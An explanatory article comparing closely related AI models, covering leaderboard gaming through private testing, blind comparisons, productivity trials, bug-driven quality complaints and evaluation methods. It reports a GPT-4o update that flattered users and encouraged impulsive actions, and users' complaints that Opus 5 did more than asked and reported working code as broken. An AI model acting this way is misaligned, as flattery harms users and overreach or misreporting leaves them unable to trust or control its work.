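Singh and colleagues studied two million contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before a release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the best result, it will probably pick a version that was lucky as well as good. To test this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

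Arena replied in *Our response* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores differed only by chance. That is correct, but a company exploits chance when it keeps the better of two scores. A 17-point gap on a leaderboard with similar margins is therefore weak evidence to a user that one of two closely related models is better.

They also disagreed about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a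 standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average.

The gain can be much larger if the versions differ, but then part of it is a real improvement, at least by the voters' standards. Arena considers helping companies find their best version a benefit. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will learn to please Arena's voters without improving their models in general. When they made Arena data 70% of a model's additional training data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure the effect on human votes.

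Arena still allows private testing. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the public release. Companies that release a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it is the one they will sell. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Since July 2025, it has strengthened its filters for repeated prompts and for attempts to make a model reveal its name, and has given more weight to contests involving rarely seen models.

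More recent leaderboards use tasks closer to those on which users say closely related models differ. One uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena considers expert-level. Arena says these prompts separate models more sharply. Another tracks agents at work and counts signals such as file downloads and users' disapproval. Its measure of how well a model responds to correction gave no credit to models that needed fewer corrections until Arena changed it in September 2026.

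Blind voting doesn't guarantee that closely related models are compared under the same conditions. In October, Arena added Fable 5.1 to its search leaderboard at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium effort, so the difference in their ratings reflects the effort settings as well as the models.

### Dividing the work between siblings

Many users who try several models give each one different work instead of choosing a winner. Vo uses Opus 5 for designs and prototypes that it can build on its own, and Sol for coding with a lot of back-and-forth. Adam Wolff of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, uses Fable for long projects and Opus at medium effort for a single code change. Price is another reason to divide work between models. The developer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison (2026), says Fable was so expensive, and cheaper models so capable, that his team began to think about "what work went where".

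Dividing work between two related models can produce better results than using either alone. In the earlier invented example, two models each averaged 70 across four tests. Giving each kind of work to the model that was better at it would raise the average to 73.5.

Mowshowitz changed his own division between July and November. Mowshowitz also summarises Anthropic's November advice, which makes it possible to compare them:

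| Work | Mowshowitz, July | Mowshowitz, November | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and brainstorming | Fable 5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, medium effort |
| Well-defined coding | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, or Sonnet 5.5 for everyday work |
| Editing | Fable 5 | Opus 5.5, max effort | Opus 5.5, medium effort |
| The hardest tasks | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

Some entries in the last two columns are general defaults rather than advice about that specific kind of work. Anthropic also suggests Haiku 5.5 for simple work in bulk and Sonnet 5.5 at low or medium effort when a person is waiting for the reply.

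In July, Mowshowitz chose models more by the type of task than by its difficulty, which was Anthropic's main criterion. He used Fable even for easy conversations, reasoning that a chat uses few tokens and that the user's time is worth far more than they cost. By November, his approach was closer to Anthropic's, but he still made an exception for editing, where he saw no reason to save on effort. He also thought Anthropic's careful matching of models and settings made the most sense for customers who use a lot of tokens. For smaller jobs, he preferred not to think about the choice.

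Anthropic previously advised users to start with the most capable model, partly because when a weaker model fails, it is harder to tell whether the model or the user's set-up caused the failure. A user who follows that advice switches to a cheaper model in the same family only after the job works.

Users soon have to reconsider how they divide work among models. Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 after 60 days, so a two-week comparison would have taken nearly a quarter of Opus 5's time as the newest Opus model. For that reason, Mowshowitz advised readers in July to worry only about big mistakes in choosing a model, and to spend less time testing and more time using what already worked.

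## How far can users' impressions be trusted?

Mowshowitz quotes a user, posting as Cyberpunk Plato, who found Opus 5 "indefinably less smart than fable" in general conversation but added that this was hard to "disentangle from placebo effect". The user knew which model was answering, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable and presents it as the more capable of the two. Someone who expects more depth from Fable may see it in the answers for that reason.

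A model's name can strongly influence how AI judges rate a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged texts labelled with the correct model name, a false one or none. With false names, Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11.3% to 51.4%. People may react to names more or less strongly than Gemini does.

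### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial by METR compared experienced programmers' impressions of AI with measurements. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers calculated:

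change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI than without it.

The developers recorded the times themselves, so they had the numbers that contradicted their impression. But nobody did the same task both ways, and the slowdown appeared only in averages over many different tasks. A user who gives some jobs to Opus and others to Fable has the same problem, because they never see how the other model would have done on the same job.

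In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant accepted that the result should make them less confident when they feel sped up. They also warned against applying it beyond the selected tasks and early-2025 models.

The slowdown is probably out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for ten returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for 47 new developers (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data weak. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with such tasks, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger.

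People may still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR inspected the public work of two people who had claimed some of the largest gains and was confident that both had overstated them.

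These studies compare working with AI to working without it, rather than comparing two closely related models. Users may also judge the quality of an answer better than they judge their own speed. But a claim that Fable saves more time than Opus needs timing data to support it.

### Why an unchanged model can seem to get worse

Users' standards rise as they get used to better models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed. A voter could choose one answer, declare a tie or say that both were bad.

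For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, because it also appeared on easy English prompts, at 1.30 points a month. Changes in who voted can't explain all of it either, because the rise within the same voter was 1.90 points a month. However, the study identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

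Preferences between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, though it had fallen during the first months of the study, when few people voted. A side-by-side preference for Fable over Opus should therefore hold up better over time than a complaint that Opus isn't as good as it used to be.

Rising standards could also put the newer of two related models at a disadvantage. Opus 5 came out 45 days after Fable 5. If users' standards were still rising as fast as in 2023 and 2024, the share of answers they rejected would have grown by about 2.5 percentage points in that time, even if the answers were of the same quality. Comparing people's first reactions to each model would then make Opus 5 look slightly worse than it was.

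### Opposite verdicts on Opus 5

The users Mowshowitz quotes contradict each other on basic points about Opus 5:

| Trait | One user | Another user |
|---|---|---|
| Standing its ground | "Folds pretty easily" | "hard-headed" |
| Comments in its code | useful and concise | so bad the user wanted to "tear out my eyeballs" |
| Speed | codes "uncannily fast" | "Slow" |
| Length of its replies | "more concise" | "More verbose than 4.8" |
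| Initiative | "very eager to leap into action" | hands work to agents, then stops |

Both sides may have described their own experience accurately, because they used different harnesses, effort settings and instructions, and compared Opus 5 with different earlier models. The language can matter too. James Moughan found Opus 5 somewhat disagreeable in general but sometimes "savage" in Chinese. A report that leaves out such details gives other users little idea of what to expect.

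Counting the posts for and against a model doesn't reliably show how many users like it, because people choose whether to post. Suppose 10,000 people try a model and 1,000 dislike it. If 10% of the unhappy users post about it and 2% of the others do, readers will see 100 complaints and 180 favourable posts. Complaints make up 36% of the posts, although only 10% of users are unhappy. If fans post more readily than critics, the posts will understate the share of users who are unhappy.

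Such posts can reveal more than how many users like or dislike a model, as the reception of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback and argues that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had little reason to invent a weakness, partly conceded the point at launch when he wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

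The research firm SemiAnalysis scored Astra at 37.6% on the alignment part of its GDPx benchmark, compared with 9.3% for Fable 5.2. Much of the difference came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting. Astra may therefore misread users in some kinds of work, as they complain, but be unusually careful in others.

### What people preferred in direct comparisons

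Hiding the models' names removes the effect of reputation and price. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, then ran a double-blind test with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote prompts that would bring out a model's personality, such as requests for life advice, and compared the two models' answers.

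They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and had no preference in 9%. Treating the conversations as independent, the calculation is:

gap = 0.48 − 0.43 = 0.05

standard error = √((0.48 + 0.43 − 0.05²) / 850) ≈ 0.033

Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

The evaluators told the models apart much better on specific traits. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a gap of about six standard errors. They also found GPT-4o less robotic, though they flagged more than half of each model's responses as robotic. The protesters had described a real difference in manner, but the test doesn't show that most people would prefer GPT-4o.

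A public website offered a similar blind test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 with GPT-5's reasoning mode off. VentureBeat reported that the site had more than 213,000 views within about a week. A slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, the opposite of Surge AI's result. These people chose to take the test and to share their results, so this is weaker evidence than Surge AI's.

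Side-by-side comparisons have also found differences between models of the same generation, not just successive ones like GPT-4o and GPT-5. *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a Scale AI leaderboard for which people chatting with one model are occasionally asked to compare its answer with one from a randomly chosen rival. In the preliminary results, gpt-5-chat led the whole leaderboard, and Scale AI found a surprisingly large difference between it and gpt-5. OpenAI had tuned gpt-5 for developers' uses, such as programming, and its strong benchmark scores didn't carry over to everyday chat.

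Claire Vo scored Opus 5 higher than Fable 5 in a blind comparison, even though she hated working with Opus. She was only one judge, but a user who sees the model's name and reads every message can easily confuse its manner with the quality of its work.

In all of these tests, people said which answer they preferred. Identifying the model is a different skill, which the tests didn't measure. Someone might recognise Opus at once from a stock phrase and still have no preference between its answers and Fable's.

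### Raters who found eight models equivalent

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 volunteers rate answers from ten AI products to 62 questions, which makes 29,140 ratings. The volunteers worked in fields such as software, education, healthcare and law. They compared each answer with a reference answer that experts had written, and rated the match from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5 (completely faithful). The researchers converted the ratings like this:

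deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

A perfect match scores 0% and a complete mismatch 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%. The other eight products did much worse, averaging between 77.6% and 80.5%. The researchers concluded that all 28 possible pairs among those eight were equivalent within five points, but this finding doesn't cover the two best models.

Equivalence testing requires the whole interval for a gap to lie within a margin chosen in advance. The researchers did this with two one-sided tests. The first test has to rule out that the first model scores at least five points higher than the second, and the other has to rule out that it scores at least five points lower. Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

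Llama, at 77.6%, and Qwen, at 80.5%, are the hardest case in the study. The paper describes an unpaired test. With the published margins for each model, an unpaired calculation gives:

standard error of the gap ≈ 2.25 points

90% interval = 2.9 ± 3.7, or −0.8 to 6.6 points

The interval extends past five points, so this calculation doesn't show equivalence. But the eight products tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.90. Using that correlation in a paired calculation gives:

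standard error of the gap ≈ 0.8 points

90% interval = 2.9 ± 1.3, or 1.6 to 4.2 points

The claim about all 28 pairs therefore seems to depend on comparing the models question by question. The paired interval also excludes zero, so Llama and Qwen can be measurably different and still equivalent within five points. With a stricter three-point margin, the researchers found 24 of the 28 pairs equivalent.

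A five-point margin is too wide to distinguish most closely related models, whose scores often differ by one or two points. The study also included no pair of closely related models. The nearest comparison was between ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which both ran GPT-5.2 and scored 80.4% and 79.9%.

Strengths and weaknesses cancelled out in these averages too. Claude and Gemini were only 2.4 points apart overall, but Claude did better on professional knowledge, with a deviation of 45.9% against Gemini's 82.7%. Gemini did better on reasoning, with 26.3% against Claude's 40.1%.

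Rating single answers leaves out most of what users say they learn from long use. The volunteers asked every question in a new chat with memory switched off, so they couldn't see whether a model would remember an instruction an hour later, recover from a mistake or report truthfully on work it had done. The rating also measured closeness to one reference answer, so a good answer that took another approach could score badly. The eight products all averaged between 1.8 and 1.9 out of 5, which left little room for a worse model to score noticeably lower.

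The ratings may also not have been fully blind. Product names were hidden, but each volunteer had already put the questions to all ten products and saved the answers, so they may have remembered or recognised which products some came from.

The ratings show that people can judge models consistently when they share a standard. Before rating, the volunteers practised on example answers and had to match expert ratings at least 80% of the time. Their agreement reached 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The people arguing about Opus 5 shared no tasks, training or reference answers.

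### Problems that people noticed and tests missed

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's results on standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

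Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks. But the small group of users had formed impressions too, and theirs favoured the update. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this probably made it more agreeable. The few people who felt uneasy after spending a long time with the model were right, despite quick approval from many users.

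Even the expert testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test to check whether that was behind their unease. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell from this case how reliable such feelings are.

Later that year, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

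- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August.
- A server fault corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects a minority of requests also lowers the average score only slightly. If the affected 16% of requests had failed 10 percentage points more often than usual, the overall score would have dropped by 1.6 points, less than the standard error of the 500-item test in the earlier example.

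The complaints were a confusing mix because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates. Contradictory reports can therefore come from several real faults at once. The bugs also distorted comparisons between sibling models. From 29 August to 2 September, the server fault still affected Sonnet 4 but no longer affected the Opus models, so anyone comparing Sonnet 4 with Opus then was partly seeing the effects of the fault. Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

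A similar case followed in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users of Claude Code reporting wildly different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
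| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The reasoning bug is the most useful of the three for judging users' impressions. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But the software deleted it on every later turn too, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools, which is what such a bug would cause. They didn't know about the bug, so knowledge of a change can't have shaped their impressions. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product.

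The complaints about the effort setting are weaker evidence, because Claude Code showed users a notice about the change, and some may have looked for a decline after reading it. Still, Anthropic had also measured slightly lower performance at medium effort in its own tests.

The instruction to write shorter messages limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

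### Which reports deserve weight

Complaints alone couldn't have told Anthropic that something was wrong. At first it struggled to distinguish the reports from the normal variation in feedback, and people complain about unchanged models too. How much a report proves depends on how often people would make it if nothing were wrong:

chance of a real fault = *f* × *h* / (*f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

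Here *f* is the share of weeks with a real fault, *h* is the chance that such a report appears in one of those weeks, and *a* is the chance that it appears in any other week. Suppose 10% of weeks have a fault. If vague complaints appear in every week with a fault and in 80% of the others, a vague complaint raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to 12%. If a reproducible example appears in half of the weeks with a fault but in only 2% of the others, it raises the chance to 74%. These numbers are invented, but they fit Anthropic's experience in 2026. The company credited users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the problems.

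Several complaints about Opus 5 are specific enough to check. Max Weinbach said it told him things were broken when they worked, and anyone with his files could compare the model's messages with the program. Another user claimed it had skipped a project's documentation, which someone could check against a record of the files it opened.

The complaint that Opus 5 does more than the user asked has especially good support. Several users made it independently, and FrontierCode's developers found the same behaviour in their tests. Repeated complaints are weaker evidence when people have read each other's posts, because later posters may be looking for a fault they have just heard about.

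A blind test can't disprove a report of personal taste. Emmett Shear is the best authority on whether talking to Opus makes him angry, but his reaction is useful mainly to people who share his tastes. The impression that Opus is "indefinably less smart" is harder to use because it doesn't point to a specific failure that others could look for. It would deserve more weight if the same user kept preferring Fable's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

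Users may document a problem well and still blame the wrong cause. The forgetfulness they noticed in spring 2026 was real, but it came from a bug in Claude Code, not from the model. Someone who blamed Opus 4.6 and switched to Sonnet 4.6 within Claude Code would have run into the same bug.

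## Which evaluation designs would separate siblings better?

People who judge a model in everyday use may be reacting to its harness, its reputation or the jobs it happened to get. Benchmarks avoid most of these influences, but many of their items are tasks that both siblings pass or both fail. Testers can do better in four main ways: choose items that match the models' level, judge whole projects as a client would, search the models' outputs for differences nobody thought to test, or assign models at random in real work without revealing their names.

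### Items matched to the models' level

In adaptive testing, a method from education, a test-taker's results so far determine which item comes next. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models. Their method relies on the item response formula, in which each item has a difficulty and a discrimination:

1. Collect many models' past results on a benchmark and use them to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each item. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models.
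2. Give the new model a first item and record whether it succeeds.
3. Estimate the model's ability from all its results so far.
4. Calculate how much information each unused item would add at that ability, and give the model the most informative one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has done a set number of items or the ability estimate is precise enough.

A model that succeeds usually gets a harder item next, and one that fails gets an easier one. This greatly reduces the number of items needed. The two siblings in the earlier example, with abilities of 3.0 and 3.5, would each need about 250 items of the ideal difficulty for an 80% chance of showing that difference, compared with about 1,750 items of difficulty 0.

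Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six open models, using saved versions from different stages of training. They used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With 50 random items, the prediction was off by 15.2 places on average. Scoring the same items by estimated ability instead of percentage correct cut the error to 11.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively cut it to 8.8. With 500 items, the adaptive method was only slightly better than a random sample, with an error of 8.3 places compared with 9.1.

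The method also avoids faulty items, because these tend to discriminate poorly between models. A random set of 100 items from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

Li, Tang and colleagues built a similar system from the results of more than 3,000 models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025). It stops testing a model when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 items, an average of 41 items gave ability estimates within 0.157 of those from the whole test, on a scale from about −3 to 3.

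Their system also separated models with tied scores. Two models got 83.3% on WinoGrande, another reasoning test, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6, because the first solved more of the hard items and the second more of the easy ones. The first model suits a customer with hard problems, but a customer whose work resembles the easy items might be better off with the second, despite its lower estimated ability.

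A short adaptive test can still be too imprecise to separate siblings. If each model's ability estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the gap between two estimates must be at least about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the standard error is 0.3, a looser limit that Li and colleagues also tried, the gap must be at least about 0.83.

In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. They warn that a subset of items can preserve the overall ranking of many models and still "reverse close models". Separating close models may take almost the full benchmark, so adaptive testing shortens the test least in the comparisons where customers most need help. If the remaining items can't separate two models, they recommend leaving the comparison unresolved.

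Testers can check whether a comparison has enough items with a ratio from Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*:

resolution ratio = number of items used / number needed to detect the observed gap

The ratio is the number of items in a test divided by the number needed to detect a given gap, which comes from the paired calculation with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the test is too small for that gap. The earlier example of a one-point gap on 500 items needed about 6,100, so its ratio is 0.08. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items but was still too small for four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten, or six when Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

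Adaptive tests have another weakness that affects the newest models most. If none of the models in step 1 solved an item, the method can't tell how hard it is. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such items get the same maximum difficulty, so a stronger new model soon reaches items that the method can't rank. The remedy is to update the estimates regularly with newer models' results. On one science test, when Li and colleagues estimated difficulty only from models released before May 2024, the average error for later models was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random mix of old and new models.

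Test makers should therefore keep some items that no current model can solve. In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, Kang and Lee (2026) do this for models that work with images. They remove items that every model solves and keep those that every model fails, because later models may solve them. But difficulty alone isn't enough. When Chen and colleagues checked the 177 FrontierMat problems on which models' scores varied, scores on only 73% of them correlated positively with scores on the other problems.

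Adaptive testing can also be slow for agents. Each item depends on the previous result, so the tasks must run one after another, and 50 tasks of up to eight hours each could take more than two weeks. Running tasks in batches is faster but matches them less precisely to the model's ability. The two siblings may also get different items, which prevents a paired comparison. A tester can avoid this by choosing items near both models' estimated ability and giving the same items to both.

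### Whole projects judged on the finished work

Long, realistic projects can show whether a model plans well, recovers from errors and delivers something a client would accept. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval are well-documented tests of this kind, and both are based on work that professionals have already done.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and reduced them to 240, leaving out work that involved physical labour, conversations with the client or a long wait for results. They also added some projects from outside the freelance market. The final set had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and was worth about $144,000 in fees. The team keeps 230 projects private so that companies can't train models on them.

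*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of office work, which covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
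|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 28.9 hours | 7 hours |
| What judges compare | AI's work with a professional's | unlabelled pieces of work by AI and professionals |
| Judges | trained evaluators, three per project | experts in the occupation |
| Average time per judgement | 11.4 minutes | more than an hour |
| Agreement between judges | 94.4% | 71% |

Judging takes a lot of labour. On the Remote Labor Index, three judges need about 137 hours in total to assess one model on all 240 projects. For GDPval's main results, three experts judged each of a model's three attempts at each of the 220 published tasks. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time if each comparison takes an hour. Experts would need less time if they ranked several models' work together.

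The judges' 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it appears. The best model at the time completed only 2.5% of projects, so judges could agree on nearly everything by rejecting nearly everything. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be more informative now that models complete more projects, though Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as their work became more complex.

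Comparing sibling models depends on how well judges can tell their deliverables apart. In the Remote Labor Index, judges could prefer either of two AI deliverables or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. In most disagreements, one judge preferred a deliverable and another called the two equal.

Imperfect judges make real differences look smaller. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and judges find it independently. GDPval's 71% agreement would then mean that each judge is right about 82% of the time. If one sibling truly did better work on 60% of tasks, a single judge would prefer it on only 56.5%. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take 194 tasks with perfect judges, but about 465 with one of these imperfect judges per task. Using a majority vote of three judges would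 reduce that to about 280 tasks, but would require 840 judgements.

Benchmarks of long projects also have too few projects to show small gaps. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired comparison on 240 projects can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more when the acceptance rate is about 40%. Even so, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* publishes automation rates without confidence intervals. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6% and its relative GPT-6.1 Terra scored 41.8%, a difference of one task after more than 200 hours of combined running time.

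Benchmarks can detect larger gaps, such as 20 points, without hundreds of extra tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives scores of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for the older Opus 4.8 on its programming benchmark, each with a margin of error of about six points.

Using AI judges makes larger tests affordable. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use, three small models from different companies gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of blinded GDPval comparisons. But judges can agree and still be wrong, for instance if none of them opens a file and notices that it is broken. AI judges greatly overrated GPT-5.5's success on the Remote Labor Index, so people should check at least a random sample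 of automated verdicts.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives the models web access and a computer's command line, then rates their work through blind comparisons. These were the ratings of two siblings in November:

| Effort | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 1866 ± 26 | 1830 ± 27 |
| Xhigh | 1836 ± 22 | 1753 ± 24 |

At max effort, Opus 5.5 leads Fable by 36 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. Reducing Fable's effort by one level lowers its score by 77 points, more than twice that lead.

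Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects. Its Elo rating combines the share of written requirements met, the quality of the analysis and the quality of the presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When the test launched in June, Fable 5 had the highest combined rating, but Opus 4.8 tied for first on presentation. A customer who mainly needs slides would learn more from the separate results than from the combined rating.

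The Remote Labor Index and GDPval miss some of what users complain about, because both give the model the full brief at the start and judge only the final deliverable. In the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that workers often have to find out what a task involves, and they found that models did worse with less context. Neither test lets a user correct the model as it works, or lowers its score for being irritating to work with.

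### Searching for differences before scoring them

Model diffing can find differences that no one suspected and so no one would have written a test for. A language model reads two models' answers to the same prompts and proposes ways they differ, and the tester checks those proposals on new prompts.

*VibeCheck* (2024) is an early example. Its developers checked it against an earlier study in which 200 people compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones, and the researchers summarised their observations as ten differences. VibeCheck found most of these, but missed that GPT-3.5 invented facts and took questions too literally. The developers blamed the GPT model that VibeCheck used to propose differences, since it probably shared these weaknesses. A similar search might describe Opus 5's irritating style well but miss its confident errors, unless the proposing model could check the facts.

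*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) sets out a stricter procedure for checking each proposal:

1. Give both models the same prompts, then divide the prompts into two groups.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first group and ask it to describe a difference.
3. Show a judge model single answers from the second group without saying which model wrote them.
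4. Have the judge score from 0 to 100 how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.

If the scores separate the two models, the difference appears on prompts that weren't used to find it. Without testing on separate prompts, evaluators could easily mistake a coincidence in the first 20 pairs for a consistent difference.

A difference can be real but too rare to matter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) therefore reports two numbers for each proposed trait, both from new pairs of answers:

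frequency = pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows the trait / pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers

Suppose the search suggests that Opus changes more code than the user asked for. In 200 new pairs, the judge sees such a difference in 60, a frequency of 30%. Opus changed more in 45 of those 60, an accuracy of 75%. If the trait had nothing to do with the model, the accuracy would be about 50%, and 75% is almost four standard errors above that.

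A tester who checks 20 proposed traits can guard against false alarms by dividing the usual 5% significance level by 20. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3, which the example would still pass.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes a method for finding much finer differences. It identifies contexts in which one model generates a piece of text more easily than the other, such as the word "were" in "if you were", or an exclamation mark after an emotional statement. To use this method, a tester needs the probabilities that each model assigns to words, which users of a chat application don't see. Differences like these are also unlikely to affect which model users choose.

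Once testers know which traits matter, they can measure them for every new model. AA-PersonalityBench, a test from Artificial Analysis, covers 30 judged personality traits and 21 measured features of communication. It could show whether two siblings differ in manner, as users reported.

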